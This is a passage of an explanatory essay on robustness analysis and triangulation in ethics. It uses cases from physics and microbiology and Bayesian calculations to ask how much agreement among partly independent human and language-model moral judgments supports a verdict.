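# Robustness and triangulation in ethics: how much agreement among partly independent human and AI moral judgments shows

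## What robustness and triangulation are, and what counts as moral evidence

Robustness analysis checks whether a result stays the same when the methods or assumptions behind it change. Triangulation uses several methods with different weaknesses to answer one question. Both are long established in the sciences, but their place in ethics is less settled. People from different cultures, rival ethical theories and, lately, language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text) often give the same answer to a moral question. Many people take this agreement as a sign that the answer is right, but whether it is one depends on what produced the agreement. Two episodes from physics and microbiology show how much the source of agreement can matter.

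### Molecules and mesosomes

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water jittered under his microscope. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts that Brown first suspected something peculiar to the plant he was studying, but then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Sixty years later the physicist Louis-Georges Gouy tested the remaining possible causes. Perrin's *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (1910) reports that the motion was the same at night in the country as by day near a busy street, and that it didn't change when Gouy gave the liquid plenty of time to reach an even temperature or cut the light a thousandfold.

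Jean Perrin, the French physicist who did most to establish that molecules exist, extended the list in *Atoms* (1913, in English 1916). Brownian motion occurs in every fluid. It goes on for years inside a sealed cell, and microscopists have seen it in pockets of liquid that had lain inside quartz for thousands of years. The substance of the grain hardly affects it, if at all, but smaller grains move more, and a viscous liquid damps the motion, so that in glycerine an observer can barely see it. One would expect this if molecules of the fluid were striking each grain from all sides, because the blows on a large grain nearly cancel out. Perrin concluded that the motion came from inside the fluid.

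Perrin's second argument drew on thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They came from phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The values ran from 60 to 75 (times 10²²); the modern figure is 60.2. Perrin wrote that this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". The philosopher Robert Hudson doesn't accept this as a case of robustness. He concludes that Perrin did not reason this way, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Seeing Things*. That is hard to reconcile with the closing pages of *Atoms*, where Perrin infers the reality of the molecule directly from the agreement of such different methods.

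Agreement among techniques was less reliable in the case of the mesosome. In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see folded membranes inside certain bacteria, and they named the structure the mesosome. Some thought it was the bacterial counterpart of the mitochondrion, and others thought it anchored the cell's DNA and pulled the copies apart at division. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, summarises the historian Nicolas Rasmussen's account, in which microscopists spent fifteen years treating images from various preparation techniques as support for the mesosome before they decided that the techniques had produced it.

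Nanne Nanninga, a Dutch microscopist, was one of those who found the fault. He had earlier described the envelopes of mesosomes in freeze-etched cells in *Structural Features of Mesosomes* (Nanninga, 1968), so for a while a quite different imaging method seemed to support the structure's existence. He then compared cells he had only frozen and fractured with cells he had first treated with osmium tetroxide, a chemical that hardens tissue. He recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* (Nanninga, 2023) that the mesosomes appeared only in the treated cells. Colleagues at conferences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues later examined frozen sections without fixing or staining them, and confirmed in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983) that mesosomes are artifacts, which form in large numbers during osmium fixation.

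Philosophers still disagree about what the mesosome case shows about robustness. Rasmussen held that robustness had failed as a test of what is real. Culp replied that microbiologists used, or could have used, robust reasoning to refute the mesosome's existence. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both Culp's reply and the importance of robustness, and credits the microbiologists with judging which experimental process was reliable. Schupbach denies that the mesosome was ever robust, since its presence depended on how the microscopist prepared the sample. Much of this disagreement seems to be about which changes in preparation count. The structure appeared under many different preparations but not without the fixative, and for years few people had tried leaving it out.

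### Invariance, lies and two kinds of variation

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the subject its first general treatment in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), which describes a four-step procedure. The investigator takes a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something; looks for what stays the same across them; works out how far that sameness extends and what it depends on; and explains where it breaks down. The last step is easy to neglect, but in Perrin's case the breakdowns (grain size, viscosity) were as informative as the constancy. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, quote a paraphrase of Wimsatt's idea, on which a result is robust if it remains invariant under several derivations that are at least partly independent.

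Wimsatt wants several derivations because the chance that all of them fail can be much lower than the chance that a single long one does. An argument with twenty steps, each 95 percent reliable, succeeds only about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). If three separate routes to the same conclusion each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand times.

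The proviso matters a great deal, and real sources seldom meet it in full. They usually have partial independence, meaning that they share some possible causes of error but not all. (Philosophers mean several different things by "independent".) A shared assumption is anything that two sources both rely on, such as a premise, a body of data, a method of training or a human disposition. Many shared assumptions are true or harmless. A shared fault is a false or distorting shared assumption that pushes several sources to the same result regardless of the truth, as osmium fixation did. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when investigators wrongly presume independence on thin evidence. Pseudorobustness here means agreement that looks like support from separate methods but comes from a shared fault.

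Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the population biologist Richard Levins, who worked with mathematical models of animal populations that all simplified nature in ways he knew to be false. In 1966 Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified nature differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models still led to similar results, those results probably did not depend on any one simplification.

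Perrin's thirteen measurements and Levins's models are both examples of robustness analysis, but Perrin's vary the method of observation while Levins's vary the assumptions. Each new method of observation provides new evidence about the world, because a new instrument could have given a different number. Varying a model's assumptions shows which results follow from which assumptions. Houkes and colleagues illustrate this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move about a checkerboard. Even if each member wants only a third of its neighbours to be from its own group, the members end up in blocks of a single group. A modeller can change the size of the board or the population, or the distance that each member can see, and check whether the blocks still form. A more ambitious test is to rebuild the result in a different framework. The philosophers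 Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman did this in 2008, when they used simulations of individual animals to recover a law about predators and prey that was first derived from equations for whole populations.

Suppose the segregation result holds in the models for every distance of vision. As Houkes and colleagues point out, we can conclude that it holds in actual cities only if we have reason to think that one of these models is right about cities. If all of them leave out something important, such as rents, the result they share may be false. Comparing the models is still useful, for example for finding out which assumption the result depends on.

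Both kinds of variation are possible in ethics. A philosopher who changes one premise of a theory and checks whether the same acts still count as wrong is doing what Levins did. Asking new people or a new language model seems more like using a new instrument, but the comparison holds only if moral judgments are responses to something, as instrument readings are.

### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

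A little probability helps to state what agreement can do. Evidence for a hypothesis is anything that makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. The probability before the evidence comes in is the prior probability, and the probability afterwards is the posterior probability. What takes one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

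posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

In a made-up example, a microbiologist thinks there is a one-in-four chance that some newly seen body exists in living bacteria. Her technique has a 0.8 probability of showing the body if it is real and a 0.2 probability of showing something like it if it is not. She uses the technique and sees what looks like the body. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Her prior odds were 1 to 3, so her posterior odds are 4 to 3, a probability of about 57 percent.

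Now suppose that her fixative creates such bodies in cells that never had them, so that the second probability is also 0.8. The ratio drops to 1, and her confidence should stay at 25 percent, however sharp the picture. People impressed by a result tend to look at the first probability, how well the truth would account for what they see, but a bad fixative changes the second. A rival explanation here is an account of why sources agree that does not require the thing they agree on to be true. The better the rival explanation, the higher the second probability and the weaker the evidence the agreement provides.

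### Lines of moral evidence

A woman in hospital asks her doctor whether her cancer has spread. It has, but the doctor thinks she will be more comfortable not knowing and tells her it has not. Suppose several language models say the doctor acted wrongly. Suppose also that a Kantian ethical theory, which condemns lying as a way of bypassing another person's reason, implies the same, and that most respondents in surveys from several countries agree. (Real surveys might show less agreement, since doctors in some places have long kept such news from patients.) The question is how much more probable all this agreement makes the hypothesis that it is wrong to deceive a patient for her comfort.

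Each of these sources is a line of moral evidence, meaning any source whose moral verdicts someone takes to bear on what is right. The label does not imply that the source is any good. A verdict is the source's answer to the moral question, not its reasons for that answer. Two respondents give the same verdict if one objects that the woman can no longer decide how to spend the time she has left and the other objects that she will find out and stop trusting doctors.

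The most familiar line of evidence is intuition about cases, the judgment people make before any argument. Some intuitions are nearly universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives Peter Singer's example, in which everyone thinks a passer-by should rescue a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruins a new suit. But fear, depression or self-interest can distort a judgment. In the same entry's example, a person facing execution may not be well placed to judge capital punishment.

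In an ethical theory, verdicts follow from general principles and the facts of the case. Theories can correct intuitions but are not wholly independent of them, because philosophers often keep or discard a principle based on how well it fits the cases they feel sure about.

Surveys, religious traditions and professional codes record the judgments of human groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable evidence that people everywhere share a few core values, such as benevolence, fairness and loyalty, but interpret and rank them differently. Large groups also change their minds about judgments that were once widely shared. Until recently, most people in the United States and Europe thought homosexuality was morally impure, but the dominant view there is now that it is not.

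Language models are the newest line of evidence. To make one, a developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of text. For each stretch of text, the network assigns probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model has no settled moral view. Given the story of the doctor, it may continue as a medical ethicist or as an uncle who thinks the old ways were kinder, depending on which continuation the text makes likely.

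Developers therefore train it further. They usually begin with examples of good answers and then use preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people or other models rate highly. The raters often follow the company's guidelines. So a finished model's verdict that the doctor acted wrongly may partly reflect the original text, the raters' own opinions and company policy, and the verdict alone does not show how much each contributed.

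### What a moral verdict could be evidence of

Perrin's measurements were evidence about molecules, but philosophers disagree about what a moral verdict could be evidence of. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, the claim that the doctor acted wrongly is a hypothesis like any other, and a verdict can be evidence for it.

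Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or a point of view. If so, agreement between surveys in different countries would show that several moral codes coincide on deceiving patients, but would not be evidence of a standard beyond those codes. Constructivists think the right answer is what people would accept under suitable conditions of reasoning, so verdicts are evidence of where such reasoning would lead. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but that there are no such facts. If an error theorist gives the hypothesis a prior probability of zero, no verdicts can raise it, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes or prescriptions, which on the usual version of the view are neither true nor false. On that version, the verdicts support no moral hypothesis, though they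 may still show how widely people share an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some expressivists, who are a kind of non-cognitivist, are still willing to call moral beliefs "true" in a thinner sense that does not involve representing a moral reality.

We can assess the inference from agreement to truth without settling this dispute. A well-known argument against moral knowledge holds that moral disputes resist resolution, and that the best explanation is that there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how defenders of moral knowledge reply with other explanations. The disputants may differ about ordinary facts, bias may distort their judgment, or the moral facts may be very complicated. An argument from agreement to truth is open to the same kind of reply. The language models may condemn the doctor because they learned from overlapping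 collections of text, much of it by authors who had absorbed modern medical ethics. The survey respondents may have grown up with the same norm, and the theory may have kept its followers partly because it condemns lies of this sort. If that were the whole explanation, all three would have condemned the doctor even if the doctor had done nothing wrong.

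## What it means for two sources to be independent

Suppose two companies each release a language model, and someone tells both models about the doctor who assured a patient that her cancer had not spread. Both models reply that the doctor acted wrongly. Call the models A and B, and let H be the hypothesis that the doctor acted wrongly. In the formulas, A and B also stand for the models' verdicts against the doctor. How much B's verdict adds to A's depends on whether the two are independent. Philosophers who write about robustness use "independent" in at least five senses, and A and B can be independent in one sense but not in another.

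### Different materials

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we should trust what we see through a microscope partly because different kinds of microscope show the same structures even though they work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence, which lines of evidence have when they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon think most philosophers have had this sense in mind, including Culp, who required that techniques not all interpret their raw data with the same theory.

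A and B only partly meet this standard. Each company hired its own raters and wrote its own guidelines, but the two collections of training text overlap, and the two networks may well have the same general design. The definition gives no way to weigh the parts that differ against the parts that don't.

It also takes no account of the question at hand. A light microscope and an electron microscope are ontically independent whatever one looks at. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that independence depends on what one is trying to measure. In their example, functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce, so the two are fairly independent ways of finding out which area of the brain is active. They are much less independent as ways of finding out which mental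 function a person is using, because both then rely on the same hypotheses about which function belongs to which area. The independence of A and B could also depend on the question. The fact that both models learned from the same writings on medical ethics hardly matters if the question is whether the doctor's words were literally false, but it may matter a great deal if the question is whether the deception was wrong.

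### Why good sources agree more often than chance

Probability theory offers sharper definitions. Two verdicts are unconditionally independent if

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B)

where Pr means "the probability of". In other words, learning A's verdict leaves the probability of B's verdict unchanged. This can look like the ideal, but good sources should fail the test.

Suppose each model condemns the doctor with probability 0.8 if the doctor acted wrongly and 0.2 if not, that H has a prior probability of 0.5, and that the models make their mistakes separately. Each model then has a 0.5 chance of condemning the doctor, so if their verdicts were unconditionally independent, both would condemn with probability 0.25. But both condemn with probability 0.64 if H is true (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.04 if it is false (0.2 × 0.2), for an average of 0.34. Once A has condemned the doctor, the chance that B will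 do so rises from 50 to 68 percent, because A's verdict is evidence for H, and if H is true, B will probably condemn the doctor too.

A little algebra gives the size of the excess for any two sources that make their mistakes separately:

Pr(A and B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B) = Pr(H) × Pr(not-H) × (a₁ − a₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

Here a₁ and a₀ are the probabilities that A condemns the doctor if H is true and if H is false, and b₁ and b₀ are the corresponding probabilities for B. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is the gap between 0.34 and 0.25. The excess disappears only if we were already certain about H, or if one of the models condemns the doctor equally often whether or not H is true. A model that answered by tossing a coin would be independent of every other model in this sense, but its answers would be no evidence about H. Stegenga and Menon credit the philosopher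 Branden Fitelson with the example of newspaper and radio reports of the same baseball game, which can be independent evidence about the game, though no one would expect them to be unconditionally independent.

There are exceptions, in which learning the truth makes independent opinions dependent. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) describes an intelligence agency which knows that two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each house, and the agents cannot talk to each other. If the suspects' movements are unrelated, the agents' opinions about the meeting are unconditionally independent. But suppose we know that no meeting will take place, and the first agent believes that one will. The first suspect must have gone out, so the second must have stayed at home, and the second agent will not expect a meeting. This happens because the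 meeting results from what the agents saw, whereas usually the truth causes what the sources report. It is hard to see how this could happen with two models that read the same story.

### Independence once the truth is settled

What we want from A and B is that nothing except the truth should link their verdicts. This is conditional independence, which consists of two equations:

Pr(A and B | H) = Pr(A | H) × Pr(B | H)

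Pr(A and B | not-H) = Pr(A | not-H) × Pr(B | not-H)

The vertical bar means "given". If we knew for certain whether the doctor acted wrongly, learning A's verdict would not help us predict B's.

Stegenga and Menon use a Bayesian network to show when to expect this. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a claim, and arrows run from each claim to the claims whose probability it directly affects. One of their historical cases fits the diagram well. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues argued that a substance that turns harmless pneumococcus bacteria virulent is DNA. This hypothesis is the top node, H, and arrows run from it to testable consequences. One, C1, is that an enzyme that breaks down DNA will stop the substance from working. Another, C2, is that the substance absorbs ultraviolet light as DNA does. An arrow runs from each consequence to a piece of evidence. E1 is what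 happened when the experimenters added the enzyme, and E2 is the absorption they measured. Other arrows run to the evidence from auxiliary assumptions, such as that the enzyme attacks only DNA or that the instrument was working properly.

To check whether E1 and E2 are independent once we know whether H is true, we look for every trail between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The ideal network has only one, E1–C1–H–C2–E2. Learning the value of a node in the middle of a trail blocks the trail, unless the arrows on both sides point into that node. Such a node, called a collider, blocks the trail until we learn its value and then opens it, as the suspects' meeting did. The arrows at H point outwards, so learning whether H is true blocks the only trail, and E1 and E2 are therefore independent given H.

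Avery's experiments had another trail between E1 and E2. He and his colleagues isolated and purified the material for every test in the same way, and critics objected that the chemical tests of the day could miss up to 5 percent protein. Arrows therefore ran from the assumption of purity to both E1 and E2, and settling H did not close that trail. Avery was right about DNA, but Stegenga and Menon still classify the argument as pseudorobust. The text that models A and B both learned from could open the same kind of trail, though Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption is a problem only if it is open to doubt.

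When the trail through H is the only one, it takes three lines to find the likelihood ratio (LR) of the two verdicts together:

LR(A and B) = Pr(A and B | H) / Pr(A and B | not-H)

= [Pr(A | H) × Pr(B | H)] / [Pr(A | not-H) × Pr(B | not-H)]

= LR(A) × LR(B)

The first line defines the ratio, and the second applies the two equations for conditional independence. In the example, each verdict has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the two together have a ratio of 16. If the odds start even, one verdict raises the probability of H to 80 percent, and both raise it to about 94 percent. If each ratio is above 1, the product is larger than either. Stegenga and Menon also prove, without using likelihood ratios, that H is then more probable given both pieces of evidence than given either alone.

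The derivation needs both equations. Suppose the models' verdicts are independent if the doctor acted wrongly, but if the doctor did nothing wrong, either both models condemn or neither does, because the same passages in their training text mislead them both. The probability that both condemn an innocent doctor is then 0.2 instead of 0.04, and the ratio for the pair is 0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2, which is less than the ratio of 4 for a single verdict.

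Schupbach doubts that the equation for not-H holds in typical robustness analyses, because a hypothesis can be false in many ways. If Brownian motion came from something in the grains and not from the fluid, seeing it in one kind of pollen would make it much more likely that the next kind shows it too. Similarly, if the doctor did nothing wrong but most recent writers on medicine believe otherwise, A's condemnation is evidence of what those writers believe, and so makes B's more likely. Stegenga and Menon reply that conditional independence is still a good account of one kind of independent evidence. But they accept that it guarantees only some increase in support, much less than people often expect from robustness, and that experimenters may seldom be able to tell whether it holds.

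### Two reports that support a claim separately and count against it together

Stegenga and Menon show that sources with different materials need not be conditionally independent. In one of their examples, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. At the scene the detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. The methods for analysing hair and blood share no important assumptions. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, while among the other suspects each figure is 40 percent. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower that probability from one half to one third.

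In another example, a nurse reports that a patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that the patient is receiving another. Each drug improves the patient's chances, but together they form a lethal toxin.

The same thing can happen with A and B. The table gives made-up probabilities for their verdicts.

| | If the doctor acted wrongly | If the doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Both models condemn | 0.1 | 0.3 |
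| Only A condemns | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only B condemns | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neither condemns | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The rows in which A condemns add up to 0.5 if the doctor acted wrongly and 0.4 if not, and B's totals are the same. Each condemnation alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so it slightly supports H. If H starts at 50 percent, learning of one condemnation without knowing the other verdict raises it to about 56 percent. Two condemnations would raise it to about 61 percent if the verdicts were conditionally independent. But the actual likelihood ratio for two condemnations is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third, so learning of both lowers H to 25 percent.

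Numbers like these could arise if A responded mainly to harm and B mainly to broken trust, and most wrongs involved only one of the two. Both models would also have to tend to condemn innocent people when the storyteller uses loaded words such as "betrayed". When both models condemned someone, the reason would then usually be the loaded words. Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived, and they don't suggest that such cases are common.

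Replying that the loaded words make A and B dependent after all, however differently the companies built them, requires judging ontic independence by the causal details of each case. That makes the notion much more like conditional independence. Stegenga and Menon consider a similar reply about the two drugs.

### Shared faults and the worth of a second verdict

Wimsatt's case for using several separate routes to a conclusion relied on reliability independence. Two sources have it if learning that one is unreliable tells us nothing about whether the other is:

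Pr(A is unreliable | B is unreliable) = Pr(A is unreliable)

This condition applies to the sources themselves, whereas the equations for conditional independence apply to their verdicts on a particular question. Whether A and B meet it depends on which fault we find. Suppose we discover that A condemned the doctor only because its raters were told to mark down any excuse for lying. If B's company wrote its own instructions, we have little reason to trust B less. But if we discover that A learned from writing that misdescribes what patients want to know, we should trust B less too, since B probably learned from much of the same writing.

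Respectable science can lack reliability independence too. Schupbach points out that Brown suspended both pollen and mineral dust in water, under much the same conditions, so a fault in one experiment could easily have been a fault in the other.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni connect this sense with conditional independence. If two methods share no systematic errors or biases, what they both measure is the only common cause of their results, and the results are independent given its value. They regard this as an ideal that real methods approach to different degrees, and they think researchers find out how close particular methods come by replicating results, calibrating instruments and investigating particular sources of error.

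The last of the five senses concerns the support that each verdict gives. Fitelson (2001), in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, developed it partly from ideas of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Write c(H, A) for the degree to which A's verdict supports H, and c(H, A | B) for the degree to which it does so when we already have B's. The verdicts are confirmationally independent with respect to H if

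c(H, A | B) = c(H, A) and c(H, B | A) = c(H, B)

If we measure support by the likelihood ratio, conditional independence is enough to ensure that B's verdict supports H equally whether or not we have heard A's. Given that H is true, or given that it is false, A's verdict doesn't change the probability of B's, so B's ratio stays at 4. But conditional independence isn't necessary. Suppose that hearing A condemn the doctor raises the probability that B will condemn from 0.8 to 0.9 if H is true, and from 0.2 to 0.225 if H is false. The verdicts are no longer conditionally independent, but B's ratio is still 4 (0.9 / 0.225), and we can still multiply the two ratios.

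This sense is perhaps the most useful for someone who has heard A's verdict and is deciding whether to consult B, because it concerns how much B's verdict would add. Here it would probably add less than A's did. Schupbach notes that observing Brownian motion in one more kind of pollen adds little for someone who has already seen it in several. Consulting a second model that learned from much of the same text may be a bit like observing another kind of pollen.

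### Juries and the limits of large numbers

If two models are not enough, one could ask a hundred. The classic argument for large numbers is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that the members of a group vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is correct then rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. On these assumptions, a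 large enough panel of models, each only slightly better than chance at medical ethics, would almost never reach the wrong majority verdict.

A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, jurors are more likely to vote "innocent" in sunny weather. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote of "innocent" is evidence that the weather is sunny, so it raises the probability that the next juror will vote the same way. Language models that never communicate can be dependent in the same way because they share training text.

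To fix this, Dietrich and Spiekermann condition on the common causes of the jurors' opinions as well as on the truth. They rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things which do not affect one another are independent given their common causes. If we hold fixed the weather, the evidence and everything else that influences more than one juror, the jurors' opinions should be independent.

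The truth is listed separately because it isn't always one of the common causes. In a poisoning case, the jurors may learn that the defendant had bought cyanide. The purchase affects their opinions and also made the murder easier, but the murder may have no effect on what they think. Dietrich and Spiekermann use "problem" to mean the truth and all the common causes, and they show that opinions are independent given the problem if two conditions hold. The opinions must not influence one another, and the truth must not result from the jurors' opinions or from the separate things that different jurors base them on, as it did with the two agents.

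This makes independence much easier to defend, but it undermines Condorcet's other premise, that each member is more likely to be right than wrong. Some problems mislead nearly everyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a team of doctors who must decide whether a woman is pregnant when her test has given a false negative. Dietrich (2008) had already argued that no single notion of probability justifies both premises.

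In their revised theorem, each juror has a probability p, greater than one half, of being right about an easy problem and 1 − p of being right about a hard one. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the problem is easy. If 80 percent of problems are easy and p is 0.6, a single juror is right 56 percent of the time and a majority of 101 jurors is right about 79 percent of the time, but no group does better than 80 percent. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, provided easy problems are more common than hard ones.

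Even that advantage can disappear if the two probabilities do not mirror each other. Suppose 60 percent of problems are easy, and each juror has a 90 percent chance of being right about an easy problem but only a 45 percent chance of being right about a hard one. A single juror is right 72 percent of the time, while the majority of a very large jury is right only about 60 percent of the time, because it gets nearly all the hard problems wrong.

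The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem, in which a very large group does only as well as the facts its members share allow. It also notes that jury theorems need a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Moral realism would supply such an answer, and constructivism could too, as long as whatever makes the answer correct was in place before the vote.

In the case of the deceived patient, suppose the influences that all the models share have an 80 percent chance of pointing them towards the right answer, whether or not the doctor acted wrongly. A large majority will then condemn the doctor with a probability of about 0.8 if the doctor acted wrongly and about 0.2 if not. The likelihood ratio of that verdict is about 4, however many more models join the panel.

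## How much support partly independent sources add

The likelihood ratios of two verdicts multiply if only the truth links them, but the second verdict adds nothing if a single influence determines both. Real panels fall between these cases, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much support their agreement provides. It shows that a larger unanimous panel can be weaker evidence than a smaller one.

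### Why ten verdicts can be worth less than three

Suppose n language models judge the doctor who deceived the cancer patient, and let H again be the hypothesis that the doctor acted wrongly. With probability s = 0.05, the models share a fault that makes them all answer "wrong" whether or not H is true, perhaps because nearly everything they learned about medicine treats any false reassurance as a betrayal. If there is no such fault, each model errs independently with probability e = 0.2.

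If the doctor did act wrongly, all n models can say so in two ways. Either the fault is present, which has probability s, or it is absent and every model gets the answer right, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ. If the doctor did nothing wrong, either the fault is present or it is absent and every model errs. The likelihood ratio is therefore

LR = [s + (1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ] / [s + (1 − s)eⁿ]

With s = 0.05 and e = 0.2, the ratio for one condemnation is 0.81 / 0.24, or about 3.4. The table covers larger panels in which every model answers "wrong". In the last two columns, H has a starting probability of 50 percent.

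| Number of models | Ratio with no possible shared fault | Ratio with a 5% chance of one | Probability of H | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 64 | 9.3 | 90% | 17% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 6.0 | 86% | 29% |
| 10 | about a million | 3.0 | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | about a trillion | 1.2 | 55% | 90% |

The ratio peaks at three models and then falls. Without the fault, ten models that are each right four times in five should all be right only about 11 percent of the time, so one or two of them should have erred even if the doctor plainly acted wrongly. With the fault, they agree every time. Each further "wrong" verdict therefore makes the fault more probable, and if the fault is present, the verdicts are no evidence of whether the doctor acted wrongly.

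In this example, a single answer of "not wrong" would strengthen the case for condemnation because it rules out the fault. Nine condemnations out of ten therefore have a ratio of 65,536. That figure depends on the extreme assumption that the fault always makes every model answer "wrong". If the fault makes each model answer "wrong" 95 percent of the time, ten out of ten has a ratio of about 4.4 and nine out of ten about 17.

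The ratio also depends on how much we know about the vote. If we learn only that most of a very large panel condemned the doctor, the ratio is close to 20 (1 / 0.05), because the majority will be right unless the fault is present. It falls to nearly 1 if we also learn that the vote was unanimous.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police identity parades. They took their error rates from experiments with staged crimes, in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48 percent of the time and would have picked an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. They then assumed that one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff steer the witnesses. In a biased parade, they assumed, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence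 are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court with 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him. The Talmud gives the procedural reason that the court had to put off sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues calculate that the rule also makes statistical sense under plausible error rates. They admit, though, that judges who talk to one another don't err independently and that the exact curves are probably wrong.

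The fall in confidence lasts only if the compromised test doesn't respond to the truth at all. Gunn and colleagues point out that if it still responds a little, a long run of agreeing results first lowers confidence but eventually raises it again, once there are enough results for the weak signal to matter.

### Splitting six sources into two groups

Agreement among six models that might all share one fault has a ratio of 6.0. The ratio is higher if the six sources, each as accurate as before, instead form two groups of three, such as three language models and three hospital chaplains from different religions. Each group still has a 5 percent chance of a fault that makes all its members condemn the doctor, but the two groups' faults are independent. Each group's agreement then has a ratio of 9.3, and because only the truth links the two groups' verdicts, the ratios multiply to about 87.

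Wholly separate faults are probably too much to hope for, since the chaplains may have read some of the same books as the models. Suppose that 0.02 of each group's 0.05 is a fault common to both groups. Let g be the chance that a group has a fault of its own when the common one is absent. To keep each group's total at 0.05 we need 0.02 + 0.98g = 0.05, which makes g about 0.031. Without the common fault, a group of three condemns unanimously with probability g + (1 − g) × 0.8³, or 0.527, if the doctor acted wrongly, and g + (1 − g) × 0.2³, or 0.0384, if not. For both groups together,

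LR = [0.02 + 0.98 × 0.527²] / [0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0384²] ≈ 0.292 / 0.0214 ≈ 13.6

So a common fault with a probability of only 2 percent cuts the ratio from 87 to 13.6. The denominator, 0.0214, is the chance that all six sources condemn an innocent doctor, and the common fault accounts for 0.02 of it. The common fault makes up less than half of each group's risk, but the separate faults add little to the denominator because both would have to occur at once.

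A third group of three with the same common fault and a fault of its own would lower the ratio to about 8.1. Halving the common fault to 0.01, while keeping each group's total at 0.05, would raise the ratio for the original six to about 23.6.

The ratio for agreement can't exceed 1/c, where c is the probability of a common fault that makes everyone condemn. This is because the numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the denominator is at least c. The limit is 50 if c is 2 percent and 20 if c is 5 percent. It holds for any number of sources, however accurate they are when the fault is absent.

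Nobody has measured s for a question like whether the doctor acted wrongly, and the ratio depends heavily on it. For three agreeing models, the ratio is about 29 if s is 0.01 but only about 3 if s is 0.2. Someone unsure about s can put the average of the candidate values into the formula, because the numerator and denominator are both linear in s.

### The effective number of sources

Statisticians often describe dependent sources with a single figure, the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. If every pair of sources has errors with the same correlation ρ, the effective number is

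n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

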